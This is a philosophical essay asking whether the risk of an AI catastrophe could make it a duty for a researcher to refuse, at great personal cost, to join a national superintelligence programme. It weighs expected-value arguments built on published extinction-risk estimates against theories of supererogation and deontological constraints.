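# Does the risk of global catastrophe make heroic refusal a duty?

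## The question and the terms it needs

Most people think they must keep their promises and leave other people's property alone, but that they need not go to prison or die for strangers, though they admire those who do. Philosophers disagree about why duty has this limit, and about whether the limit changes when very many lives are at stake. AI has made the second question practical, because some of the people who build the most capable systems say the technology could kill everyone.

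Suppose a government orders a researcher to join a national programme to build AI far more capable than any human. She has studied the plans and believes the programme may kill everyone. If she refuses, she will spend ten years in prison or, in a harsher variant of the case, be executed. She cannot stop the programme alone, because hundreds of other people work on it and the government will look for someone to replace her. If she complies, nothing bad happens to her unless the programme kills everyone.

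*Heroic refusal* means declining to take part in a project even when refusing would bring severe personal harm, such as prison or death. It goes well beyond resignation. Jacob Coxon, whose departure from the AI company Anthropic is reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), gave up his job but not his liberty. On the ordinary view, the researcher would act magnificently by refusing but would do nothing wrong by joining. Whether that view still holds when the possible catastrophe is so large depends on several distinctions that everyday talk tends to blur.

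### Duty, permission and cost

An act is *wrong* when it is morally forbidden, like lying to a friend to get a loan. An act is *obligatory* when not doing it would be wrong, like repaying the loan. An act is *optional* when it is neither wrong nor obligatory, like cycling to work instead of taking the bus. *Supererogatory* acts are optional acts that are also morally good to do. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is very good but not required. J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958) made such acts a subject for modern philosophers, who still disagree about why they are not obligatory.

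Calling the researcher's refusal obligatory, then, means that joining would be wrong, but it doesn't imply that anyone should blame her for joining. A witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened her children may act wrongly, and few people would hold it against her. Similarly, one can think that someone who joins a dangerous programme to escape execution ought to have refused, and still feel only sympathy for her.

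Two further ideas explain why many philosophers deny that people must always do what would have the best results. A *constraint* is a moral prohibition that holds even when breaking it would do more good. A shopper may not take twenty pounds from a stranger's wallet and give it to a charity, even if the charity would make far better use of the money. A *prerogative* is a moral permission to do less than the best because doing the best would demand too much of the agent. A nurse may go home to sleep after a long shift, although the patients would do better if she stayed. The researcher who joins to stay out of prison seems at first to be relying on a prerogative, but if joining makes her a participant in killing, a constraint may forbid it.

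*Demandingness* is how much a moral theory requires people to give up. A rule that everyone give a tenth of their income to the poor is fairly demanding. It would be far more demanding to require everyone to keep giving until the next gift would hurt them more than it helped anybody else, and many people take that as a reason to reject such a rule.

### The argument that she must refuse

The argument for a duty starts from ordinary thinking about personal sacrifice. It is meant to show that this thinking does not support the ordinary conclusion that heroic refusal is admirable but not required. The argument has five premises.

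1. Her refusal would lower the probability of catastrophe.
2. The expected harm that her refusal would avert, summed over all the people at risk, is vast.
3. Only the cost to her makes refusal optional.
4. That cost excuses her only up to some amount of harm averted.
5. The harm averted here exceeds that amount.

So refusal is obligatory.

In premise 4, "excuses" means that the cost makes joining permissible, not that joining is wrong but forgivable. On that reading, the conclusion follows. If the cost was the only thing keeping her from having a duty to refuse, and it no longer makes joining permissible, then she has that duty.

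An act consequentialist, who holds that one must always do whatever has the best expected results, needs only the first two premises, since one prison term or one death weighs little against a vast expected harm. Premises 3 to 5 are meant for people who reject that view. According to these premises, the researcher has a prerogative, but it no longer applies. This makes the argument harder to dismiss than a simple appeal to the greater good, because someone who rejects act consequentialism may still accept every step.

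Small cases make premise 4 appealing. A passer-by must ruin her new coat if that is what it takes to pull a child out of a pond, but she need not ruin it to rescue a stranger's umbrella. Such cases support *stakes-scaling*, the view that the sacrifice a person must make grows with the harm it would avert. But they do not quite establish premise 4, because the required sacrifice could grow with the stakes and still level off short of ten years in prison, or short of death. The argument depends on the stronger claim that a person must make even sacrifices this great if they would avert enough harm.

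The other premises are also open to doubt. Her refusal may leave the probability of catastrophe unchanged, or raise it, if the government replaces her with someone less careful. The vast total in premise 2 adds together very small reductions in risk for billions of people, and some philosophers deny that small benefits to many can together outweigh a grave loss to one. Premise 3 is doubtful because many acts that require little sacrifice are optional too, such as bringing cake to the office, so something besides the size of the sacrifice may explain why she is free to join. And a critic who agrees that the excuse stops applying at some point can still deny that it stops applying here, perhaps because a tiny chance of saving everyone counts for less than saving thousands of people for certain.

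### From a small probability to a number of deaths

How vast is the harm in premise 2? The answer depends on the *difference made*, written *d*: the amount by which her refusal lowers the probability of catastrophe. About eight billion people are alive, so if the catastrophe would kill all of them,

expected deaths averted = *d* × 8 billion.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% if she joins and 9.9999% if she refuses. Then *d* is one in a million, and her refusal averts 8,000 expected deaths. If *d* is one in a billion, it averts 8. If *d* is one in eight billion, it averts only one, and a refusal that deprives her of ten years of liberty looks optional again.

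"Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *d* is one in a million, her refusal has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone and will almost certainly save no one. (If the refusal could either help or do harm, *d* is the chance that it helps minus the chance that it harms.) On this argument, that chance counts as much as saving 8,000 people for certain. If it does, premise 5 is hard to reject, at least when the penalty is prison, because few people would say that someone may let 8,000 others die to spare herself ten years in a cell.

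The formula is crude in other ways. It leaves out people not yet born, who would raise the total enormously, and any good the programme might do if it went well, which would lower it. It also assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone, whereas several estimates cited in this debate cover much less severe events.

### What informed people say about the risk

A refusal can't remove more risk than exists, so *d* can be no larger than the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. That probability also helps determine whether the researcher's fear is reasonable.

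Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was giving his own estimate, not Anthropic's, and he later described the risk from models already available as low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. His worry, like the researcher's, concerns systems that do not exist yet.

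Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay for Time magazine, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans at about 50%. He says this number is not precise. It reflects his view that several basic disputes about the future and safety of AI are unresolved and will stay so until it is too late to change course, so it does not simply correct Hubinger's estimate, which was a lower bound with a ten-year deadline. Irving thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will settle the outcome, but he does not say that the deaths would fall within that period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there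 is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

People who volunteer such numbers in public may be more worried than their colleagues. Surveying the wider field partly guards against that, and the largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers at intervals since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. When AI Impacts asked that question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites the 2023 figures for comparison with its own poll of an audience at Harvard.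 That audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and its mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, so the results evidently depend a great deal on who answers.

The AI Impacts survey has similar problems. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about a tenth replied. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also well over eighteen months old when they were published, a long time in this field. The question also covers outcomes other than death. A future in which AI systems hold all the power and humans live on under them would count as a yes, so the formula above would overstate the number of lives lost.

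People who forecast for a living or a hobby give much lower figures. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Under the same two conditions, the figures for the years up to 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. An earlier study of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

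Headlines often don't distinguish between these events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts polled in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, even with no deaths. Multiplying that percentage by eight billion people would therefore overstate the expected deaths.

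### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics object to putting a number on the risk at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put it at 10% to 20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks such predictions tell us little about the world. They are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes in a recent book quoted by The Irish Times. Estimates did vary widely in a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a further group said nobody knows enough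 to give a figure.

Rain forecasters can check how often it rained on the days to which they gave a 10% chance, but Hubinger's figure can't be checked this way. If humanity dies out, no one will be left to check it. If humanity survives the decade, that won't refute the figure, just as rolling a two doesn't refute the claim that a die had one chance in six of showing a four. Better evidence about how AI systems behave could reasonably raise or lower the estimate, but it would not turn it into a measured frequency.

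In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport questions the mechanism instead. He does not believe that agents built on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can become superintelligent on their own and threaten human survival. But he thinks they can do great harm when companies give them hacking tools and leave them unsupervised. If he is right, the researcher's programme may be reckless without threatening everyone, and premise 2 would have to be narrowed.

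I think the charge of guesswork weakens the argument, but less than one might expect.

Not knowing a probability is no reason to set it at zero, and Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the pessimists. Suppose the researcher's refusal would remove one part in 100,000 of whatever risk exists. It would then avert 40,000 expected deaths if the risk is Irving's 50%, 8,000 if it is a flat 10%, and about 300 if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even 300 lives is a lot compared with one prison term. But the critics have a point that such totals are easy to produce. Almost any invented probability gives an impressive number of deaths when multiplied by eight billion people, and a duty to go to prison should have a firmer basis than an invented probability.

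The share of the risk that one refusal removes is far harder to estimate than the risk itself. If we accept the 0.38% figure and assume the researcher is nearly irreplaceable, so that her refusal removes a thousandth of the risk, she averts about 30,000 expected deaths. If we accept Irving's 50% but assume her refusal removes only one part in a hundred million, she averts 40. None of the surveys asked about this share, and people who take the danger seriously disagree even about whether a refusal lowers or raises the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and stays in his job. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk.

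## What makes an act supererogatory, and whether stakes can change it

According to premise 3, the researcher's refusal is optional only because of how much she would have to sacrifice. If something else also makes it optional, she could be free to join even after we agree that ten years in prison is no longer too much to ask of her.

### The soldier and the grenade

Before Urmson, moral philosophers usually sorted actions into duties, wrongs and matters of indifference, such as choosing an ice cream flavour. Urmson attacked that scheme in "Saints and Heroes", though he thought some heroism fits it. A doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city is doing his duty, and he counts as a hero because fear would drive most doctors away. A heroic act can therefore be a duty, so calling the researcher's refusal heroic doesn't settle whether she is permitted to join.

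In a case Urmson discusses, a live grenade slips from someone's hand during grenade practice and rolls towards the squad, and one soldier throws himself on it and dies. According to Archer's *Heroic Supererogation*, Urmson denied that this was the soldier's duty because nobody could reasonably have demanded it of him, and nobody could have blamed him for staying where he was. His act was obviously not wrong or morally indifferent either, so it has no place in the old scheme, which sorts every act into one of those three categories.

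But if jumping on the grenade was the best thing he could do, why didn't he have to do it? Dorsey (2013), in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier, who points out that everything from the moral point of view favours a supererogatory act and nothing counts against it. The soldier's wish to live is a reason to stay put, but it doesn't look like a moral reason. Three claims seem true and cannot all be true:

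- Jumping is morally better than staying put.
- Staying put is permissible.
- One must do whatever one has most moral reason to do.

Act consequentialists reject the second claim. Anyone who agrees with Urmson must reject the third, and then explain where duty stops and why.

Urmson's soldier saves a handful of people by jumping on a grenade. To see whether stakes matter, suppose instead that the grenade is rolling towards a munitions store, and that an explosion there would kill 8,000 people in the next town. The researcher averts the same number of expected deaths if *d* is one in a million, but the soldier would save the 8,000 for certain. Someone who is sure that the soldier has no duty to jump to save his squad may be less sure that he has no duty to jump to save the town.

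### Cost, and whether it has a ceiling

The most popular explanation of where duty stops is that there is a limit to the sacrifices people must make. John Rawls wrote that supererogatory acts would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". This fits Urmson's case, since the soldier would have to smother the grenade if he could do it with a steel lid at no risk.

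Rawls also wrote that we are released from the duty to do a good act "when the cost to ourselves is considerable" (quoted in Benn 2017, *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*). If "considerable" means large in itself, the stakes change nothing, because dying is just as great a loss whether a squad or a town is in danger. If it means large compared with the good done, the 8,000 residents matter a great deal. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, described ordinary morality in the comparative way. *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* (Archer 2016) quotes a passage in which he says people must help others when this takes no sacrifice, or one "very much less in importance than the service rendered". Ten years of one person's liberty is surely much less important than 8,000 lives, so something close to premise 4 already appears in one standard description of common sense, although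 Sidgwick may have been thinking of much smaller services.

Benn uses cost differently, to define when an act is optional. She starts from acts that both fulfil a duty and exceed it, such as promising someone £100 and then giving them £200. Because of such acts, we can't define optional acts simply as acts that fulfil no duty. She instead defines the *bare minimum* as the least costly permissible act open to a person. An act is then optional, in the sense that matters for supererogation, if it is permissible and costs, or risks costing, more than the bare minimum. This cost is comparative, so someone who finds £20 in the street and gives half to charity bears a cost because she could have kept it all, even though she goes home £10 richer.

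To apply this to the researcher, we first need to know which acts are permissible. If she may join, then joining is the bare minimum and refusing goes beyond it. If she may not join, then the bare minimum is the way of refusing that requires the least sacrifice, even though it puts her in prison. Benn accepts that duty may sometimes require enormous sacrifices, so her account allows that high stakes could make joining wrong. But it can't establish whether they do, and it doesn't support premise 3, because comparing sacrifices ranks the permissible acts without determining which acts are permissible.

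Other people would put a fixed limit on duty. For example, a person might have to ruin her coat or lose her savings to save others, but never give up life or limb. James Fishkin, whom Archer also quotes, held that no one has a duty to make sacrifices beyond certain limits, and that acts beyond them are heroic. If the limit is death, the soldier need not jump even to save the town, and the researcher who faces execution may join however large *d* is. But if she faces only prison, she could still have a duty to refuse.

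Ulla Wessels, in her chapter of Cowley's *Supererogation* (2015), argues against any limit that is the same in every situation. However badly off someone already is, we can imagine a gain, such as preventing many deaths, so great that she must endure one more moment of pain to secure it. That seems right, but a moment of pain adds little to an already heavy burden. A defender of the limit could accept any number of such additions and still deny that anyone must take the single step from life to death.

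Risk is a harder problem for the fixed limit. The soldier surely has to accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying to save the town, and perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the duty stops somewhere before certain death, no matter how many people live in the town, it is hard to say at what probability it stops, or why.

Wessels also states the relation between stakes and cost more exactly. In a choice between two acts, she measures how far one goes beyond duty with a function of four quantities. For the researcher it would be

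*S*(good done by refusing, good done by joining, her welfare if she joins, her welfare if she refuses),

and refusing is supererogatory if *S* is greater than some threshold *z*. *S* goes down as refusing does more good, and up as refusing leaves her worse off. So raising the stakes pushes refusal towards duty.

But *S* could keep falling as the number of lives grows and still level off just above *z*. Wessels deliberately leaves the exact shape of the function to a fuller theory, so her account doesn't settle premise 4.

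### Gifts and reasons

In *Supererogation* (1982), David Heyd treats freedom as more basic than personal sacrifice. On his view, supererogatory acts have a special value because people do them freely, for someone else's good, when nobody has a claim to them. The soldier's act is a gift to his comrades, and it would be less like one if he owed it to them.

On Heyd's view, greater stakes make the gift larger but don't turn it into a duty. If he is right, premise 3 is false, and the size of the catastrophe does not by itself give the researcher a duty. But his view explains why it is good that some acts are optional better than it explains which acts are optional. A passer-by who pulls a child out of a pond may do it freely and gladly, even though she is obliged to do it. And if free giving is only one valuable thing among others, 8,000 lives presumably outweigh it. To keep the stakes from mattering,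 Heyd would need to say that the people in the town have no claim on the soldier at all, which is exactly what someone who thinks the soldier must jump would deny.

A fourth answer distinguishes two kinds of strength a reason can have. A reason has *requiring strength* if it can make it wrong not to do something, and *justifying strength* if it can make something permissible that would otherwise be wrong. Joshua Gert drew this distinction for rational action, and Douglas Portmore applied it to morality. On Portmore's view, as Dorsey describes it, the soldier's interest in staying alive has justifying strength but no requiring strength, so it makes staying put permissible without making it wrong to jump. This removes the puzzle, because the soldier can have most moral reason to jump and still be allowed not to.

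Higher stakes can easily make jumping a duty. The soldier may stay put as long as his reason to live has at least as much justifying strength as the danger to the others has requiring strength. If each extra life at risk adds the same requiring strength, and his own life has only finite justifying strength, then he must jump once enough lives are at risk.

Joseph Raz has a related view on which the soldier has permission to disregard certain reasons altogether. Their weight doesn't matter while he has that permission, so higher stakes could oblige him only by cancelling it.

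Dorsey argues that views of this kind allow too much by comparing two men who each want a car. Gus has inherited some money. He can buy the car, which would let him see much more of his partner in a distant town, or give the money to Oxfam and save ten people from death. Giving it away seems supererogatory, so Gus's interest in the car must be strong enough to justify letting ten people die. Stan wants a car for the same purpose, and can get the money by beating up Jerry, who has also inherited some. Most of us think it would be permissible to beat someone up if that were the only way to save ten lives, so the reason to save ten must be at least as strong as the reason not to beat Jerry. If the car justifies failing to save ten, then, it should also justify beating Jerry, which is absurd. The argument still works with a hundred lives, if ten seem too few.

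Portmore's distinction suggests a reply. Write *J* for justifying strength and *R* for requiring strength. The two judgments that lead to the absurd result are

*J*(car) ≥ *R*(saving ten) and *J*(saving ten) ≥ *R*(not beating Jerry).

These inequalities together imply *J*(car) ≥ *R*(not beating Jerry) only if *R*(saving ten) is at least as great as *J*(saving ten), meaning that the reason to save ten people requires as strongly as it justifies. It may not, because saving ten lives may be enough to justify hurting Jerry but not enough to require Gus to give up his car.

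This reply creates a problem for the argument about the researcher. If saving lives justifies far more than it requires, then 8,000 expected deaths might easily justify her in breaking her contract or leaking the plans without requiring her to go to prison. Showing how much good her refusal would do is therefore not enough to establish a duty. The argument would also have to show that the requiring strength of the reason to save lives keeps growing with the number of lives.

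### What others may demand

The last answer builds on Urmson's two reasons. It holds that duties are acts that other people may demand of us and may blame us for not doing, an idea Archer traces to John Stuart Mill and Stephen Darwall. Nobody could demand that the soldier jump, so he had no duty to do it.

It matters who is making the demand. The other members of the squad could have jumped themselves, so they are badly placed to complain that he didn't. The people in the town have no such chance, and there are 8,000 of them, so it is much less obvious that they can't demand that he jump. Similarly, the researcher's colleagues could hardly insist that she go to prison while they carry on working, but the billions of people whom the programme endangers never had the option of refusing. So on this account, greater stakes can turn an optional act into a duty if they make it reasonable to demand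 what would otherwise be too much to ask.

High stakes could also count against a duty to refuse. Michael Ferry ties duty to the value of holding people to account, and Archer adds Benn's worry that very high demands may lead people to behave worse. If treating refusal as a duty made worried researchers hide their doubts, or left the programme to people who had none, the danger of catastrophe would be a reason not to demand refusal.

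Blame is a less reliable guide to duty than Urmson assumed, since people who act wrongly may have an excuse. If we wouldn't blame the soldier for letting the town burn, that may be because he had a right to stay put, or because his terror of dying excuses him.

The accounts come out as follows.

| Account | What makes the best act optional | Can greater stakes make it a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | The cost to the agent is considerable | Yes, if the cost is measured against the good done; no, if it is measured alone |
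| Benn | It costs more than the cheapest permissible act | Perhaps; cost does not decide what is permissible |
| Fixed limit | It would take the agent's life or limbs | Yes if the penalty is prison, no if it is execution |
| Heyd | Its value lies in being freely given | Not by themselves |
| Gert and Portmore | Self-interest justifies not doing it | Yes, if more lives add enough requiring strength |
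| Mill and Darwall | Nobody may demand it | Yes, if the people at risk may demand it |

### Archer's case against sacrifice

Archer attacks premise 3 more directly. People who think all supererogatory acts involve sacrifice usually rely on what Archer calls the *No Cost Principle*: if one act is morally better than another and requires no more sacrifice from the agent, then doing the worse one is wrong. Archer thinks this principle is false. His main example is a real Londoner known as the Free Help Guy, who offered help to strangers on the internet. He helped one man find his estranged father and several people find jobs. He did not call this altruism, since he thought he got more out of it than anyone else did.

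Another man, No Help Nigel, finds helping people even duller than daytime television. He and Guy each have a free afternoon and can either help people or watch television, which bores them both. The No Cost Principle requires Guy to help, because he would enjoy it more, but allows Nigel to watch television. Nigel escapes the duty because he is less kind, and Archer finds the same unfairness in more serious cases. Of two people who could hide Jews from the Nazis, the one with the more developed conscience would suffer more from doing nothing. Hiding them would therefore be a smaller sacrifice for her overall, and the principle would place the heavier duty on her.

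Benn avoids this problem by leaving moral satisfaction out of the calculation and asking how much the act would burden someone with the same tastes but only the most basic concern for others. Guy's pleasure in helping then no longer counts as a benefit to him, so his afternoon is no less of a sacrifice than Nigel's.

Archer would rather give up the link with sacrifice. He thinks duty has limits because people need space to choose and pursue their own projects, even when those projects aren't the best thing for them. Guy, for example, could have spent his afternoons collecting stamps. Archer draws on Violetta Igneski, who argues that the duty to help others includes giving them a chance to lead meaningful lives, so we must be allowed to lead such lives ourselves.

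If Archer is right, premise 3 is false as it stands, but the researcher's position hardly changes. Ten years in a cell would take away nearly all her space for projects, and execution would take away all of it. If the chance to lead a meaningful life is what matters, the catastrophe would also deprive billions of people of it. In his encyclopedia entry, Archer rejects sacrifice as a general account of supererogation, but he thinks it best explains why heroic acts like the soldier's are optional, since the soldier would have been obliged to save his comrades if he could have done so safely.

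A narrower premise therefore survives, namely that *heroic* rescues are optional because of the sacrifice they involve. Optional favours such as bringing cake to the office don't count against it, because nobody would have a duty to bring cake even if it involved no sacrifice.

### Heroes who say they had no choice

Franz Jägerstätter was a Catholic farmer in Upper Austria with a wife and three small daughters. When the German army called him up in 1943, he refused to fight because he believed the war was unjust and taking part would be a sin. He offered to serve as a medic instead. His bishop told him to think of his family. A military court sentenced him to death, and the regime had him beheaded that August. The Catholic Church beatified him in 2007. Many people who admire him would say he went far beyond his duty, but he thought he had to refuse.

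Heroes typically say they only did what they had to do. John Weidner of the Dutch resistance helped Jews to escape and was severely beaten by the Gestapo. Asked if he had done something extraordinarily good, he answered, "I did my duty. That is all", according to Archer (2015) in *Saints, Heroes and Moral Necessity*. Raoul Wallenberg left neutral Sweden for Budapest, where he handed out protective passports, even climbing onto deportation trains to do so. Archer reports that when a friend asked him to take more care of his safety, Wallenberg replied that he had no choice. If such people are right about what they had to do, a heroic act can be a duty even when it involves great sacrifice.

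Perhaps they are only being modest, as Urmson suggested. That may be true of Wesley Autrey, who jumped onto New York subway tracks to save a stranger and said afterwards that he had done nothing spectacular. Modesty is a poor explanation in Jägerstätter's case, because he could still have saved himself by agreeing to serve when he told people that he had to refuse.

Archer and his co-author Michael Ridge think that heroes honestly mistake what is optional for what is required. Many moral exemplars identify so closely with their moral goals that they no longer distinguish these goals from their own interests, which leads them both to act better than other people and to make this mistake. This would explain why we can admire heroes and still disagree with them, but it assumes that they are wrong. Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay, whose arguments Archer summarises, think that heroes are probably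 better judges of morality than the rest of us. It would be strange to treat someone as a model of how to live and assume that he is wrong about why he lived that way. Onlookers may also have a motive to call such acts optional, since otherwise many of them have failed in their duty.

Still, a feeling of duty can't prove much alone. Many of the men who did fight for Germany thought it was their duty too.

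Archer himself prefers to read heroes as describing what their character makes them unable to do, not what duty requires. He borrows this reading from Bernard Williams, who distinguished what a person ought to do from what she *must* do. If I say that I cannot lie and then deliberately lie, I was wrong about myself, whereas if I had said only that I ought not to lie, that may still be true. Williams thought that some people are incapable of certain acts because of their moral character, and that they endorse this incapacity and would not try to overcome it. His example was Martin Luther, who, when asked to take back his writings, said he could do no other. On Archer's reading, Wallenberg could not have gone home, but someone else in his position might have been able to, and would have done nothing wrong by going.

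Archer concludes from this that heroes who could not have acted otherwise make no sacrifice, because a sacrifice requires an alternative that would have left the person better off. A man who hands his wallet to muggers because they would otherwise beat him and take it anyway limits his losses but makes no sacrifice. If Wallenberg was incapable of staying at home, he had no such alternative, so he made no sacrifice either. By the same reasoning, if Jägerstätter was incapable of fighting, he lost his life without making a sacrifice. Archer thinks we resist this conclusion because we ignore how things looked to the hero. But it is more natural to say that Jägerstätter gave up a great deal, and that his character made him unable to do otherwise.

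Jägerstätter doesn't fit well with the reading that such a person is reporting only what he himself is incapable of. In his notes, he asked whether a Catholic could fight for National Socialism, and the reasons he gave would apply to any Catholic in his place. He wouldn't need such reasons if he were reporting only his own incapacity. Ton van den Beld thinks that people who say they are morally incapable of something mean "I ought not and I shall not". Archer replies that this doesn't fit rescuers who, decades later, still described having been unable to stand by. Van den Beld's account fits Jägerstätter much better than it fits those rescuers.

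So it is best to read him as literally claiming a duty, and he could have had one in several ways. Hale and Finlay would say that anyone in his position had the same duty. Vanessa Carbonell thinks that duties depend partly on what a person knows, so people who understand a wrong better may have to do more about it. On her view, the researcher who has studied the plans could have a duty to refuse even if a colleague who has never seen them does not.

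Dorsey offers a compromise. He thinks heroic acts are moral duties, but that people don't always have to do what morality requires, all things considered, because their own interests count too. He imagines Rose, a comfortable retiree who spends much of her time and money supporting a family in trouble. If morality requires this of her, but she could reasonably enjoy her pension instead, then she does more than she has to, all things considered, but no more than morality requires. Likewise, Jägerstätter would be right that morality required him to refuse, and his admirers would be right that he could reasonably have chosen to live. On this view, it is easy to establish that the researcher has a moral duty to refuse, without arguing about how much she would sacrifice. But that duty doesn't settle what she should do, because she would still have to weigh ten years of her life against the danger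 to everyone else. The stakes would matter in that decision, rather than in establishing the duty.

None of these versions makes Jägerstätter's duty depend on how many people he could save. One farmer's refusal was never going to change the course of the war, so *d* was practically zero for him. He refused because of what he would have been taking part in. If he had a duty, it was one that a person can have even when refusing achieves nothing, so his case doesn't support stakes-scaling.

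### Refusing in the more useful way

Suppose that the researcher may join after all. She may still not be free to refuse in any way she likes.

Wessels shows why with an invented example about donations. A gift of €50 saves one life, €5,000 saves 100, €10,000 saves 101 and €10,050 saves 200. Suppose the donor has a duty to give €50, and that giving €5,000 or more goes beyond duty. Wessels thinks she may not give exactly €10,000, because for another €50, which would make little difference to her by then, she could save 99 more people. So she has a *conditional duty*: she need not give as much as €10,000, but if she does, she must add the €50.

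This has the odd consequence that the donor who gives €10,000 acts wrongly and the donor who gives €5,000 does not, although the first saves one more life. Wessels replies that two acts can both be wrong without being equally bad, as with pinching one's brother for no reason and killing a hundred people.

The duty is easier to accept when the better option requires no more sacrifice. Wessels mentions someone who works twenty hours a week for a charity that spends much of its income on administration, when she could work the same hours for a more efficient one. Similarly, Theron Pummer argues in "Whether and Where to Give" (2016) that it can be wrong to give money to a charity that does much less good than another, even if it would not have been wrong to keep the money.

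Suppose the researcher will get ten years in prison whether she refuses quietly or explains her reasons in public. If she refuses quietly, *d* is one in a billion and she averts 8 expected deaths. If she speaks out, some of her colleagues may leave too, so *d* is one in a million and she averts 8,000. Then it would be wrong to refuse quietly, even if it would be permissible to join. The distinction between justifying and requiring explains how this is possible. Her wish to stay out of prison can justify joining, but it can't justify refusing quietly rather than publicly, because she goes to prison either way.

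Real choices are rarely this simple, because speaking out might bring a longer sentence or expose her family to harassment, and it might make the government more secretive without making it more careful. Even small extra sacrifices raise a problem, which Wessels illustrates by supposing that every further €50 saves another hundred people. A donor who has given €10,000 must then add €50, and then another €50, until she has given more than she can afford. Wessels answers with what she calls a bulk discount, which means that the more a person has already given, the less she has to add. Wessels admits that the total can still pass any limit, only more slowly. A researcher who volunteers for prison could therefore acquire a series of duties to run further risks, which she would never have had if she had joined.

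Conditional duties also apply to people who join. The programme might offer the researcher two posts with the same pay and the same dangers for her, one testing its systems for dangerous behaviour and one making them more powerful. She should then take the testing post if it would make a catastrophe less likely. She can accept this without believing that anyone has a duty to go to prison.

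## Whether refusing is a rescue or the avoidance of harm

Jägerstätter's reason for refusing did not depend on saving anybody, and the researcher could think about her choice in the same way. The five-premise argument treats her refusal as a kind of rescue, but refusing to build something dangerous may be more like avoiding harm to others. People generally have to accept larger sacrifices to avoid harming others than to help them, so she might have a duty to refuse even if the programme threatened only one person.

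### Dying rather than killing

Suppose a woman and a stranger have both swallowed a deadly poison, and there is only one dose of the antidote. If the dose is hers, she may drink it, although the stranger will die. If it is his, she may not stab him to take it, although she will die without it. One person lives and one dies either way, but drinking her own dose only *allows* a death, while stabbing him *causes* one.

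Most philosophers who reject consequentialism accept both judgments. *Deontology*, a handbook chapter on theories that include constraints, holds that people may have to give up even their lives rather than breach a serious constraint, whereas their duty to do good is limited. This suggests a shorter argument for refusal:

1. No one may kill an innocent person to save her own life.
2. Taking part in the programme is morally equivalent to killing.
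3. So the researcher may not take part, even to save her own life.

If she may not take part to escape execution, she may not take part to escape prison either. This argument holds even if there is only one innocent victim, so it doesn't depend on how fast the required sacrifice grows with the stakes or on whether tiny risks to billions of people add up.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, some philosophers let a person's own interests weigh against every duty, including the duty not to kill. They can still accept step 1. If killing someone were permissible only when it saved at least 100 lives, and a person could count her own life as ten, it would still be wrong for her to kill just to save herself. Others, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and Helen Frowe, think the killer's own interests never help to justify the killing.

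Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm distinguish between ways of killing. If a runaway trolley is about to hit you, some philosophers would let you divert it onto a side track where it will kill a bystander, but not stop it by throwing the bystander in front of it. Throwing him uses his death to save you, while diverting the trolley kills him only as a side effect. Nobody in the programme wants anyone to die, so if the researcher joins to escape execution, any deaths will be a side effect of what she does. A defender of the trolley exception might therefore reject step 1 in her case. But permission to divert a trolley towards one bystander may not extend to diverting it towards a crowd, so whether the exception covers her may depend on how many people the programme endangers.

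It may seem odd that morality can require the woman to die in one version of the antidote case but not the other, when she would lose just as much in both. Shelly Kagan, David Sobel and Liam Murphy have objected that people who call a moral theory too demanding treat some kinds of loss as more important than others without justifying the difference. In *Dimensions of Demandingness* (2016), Fiona Woollard agrees that people make this distinction, but she thinks there is more than one good explanation for it.

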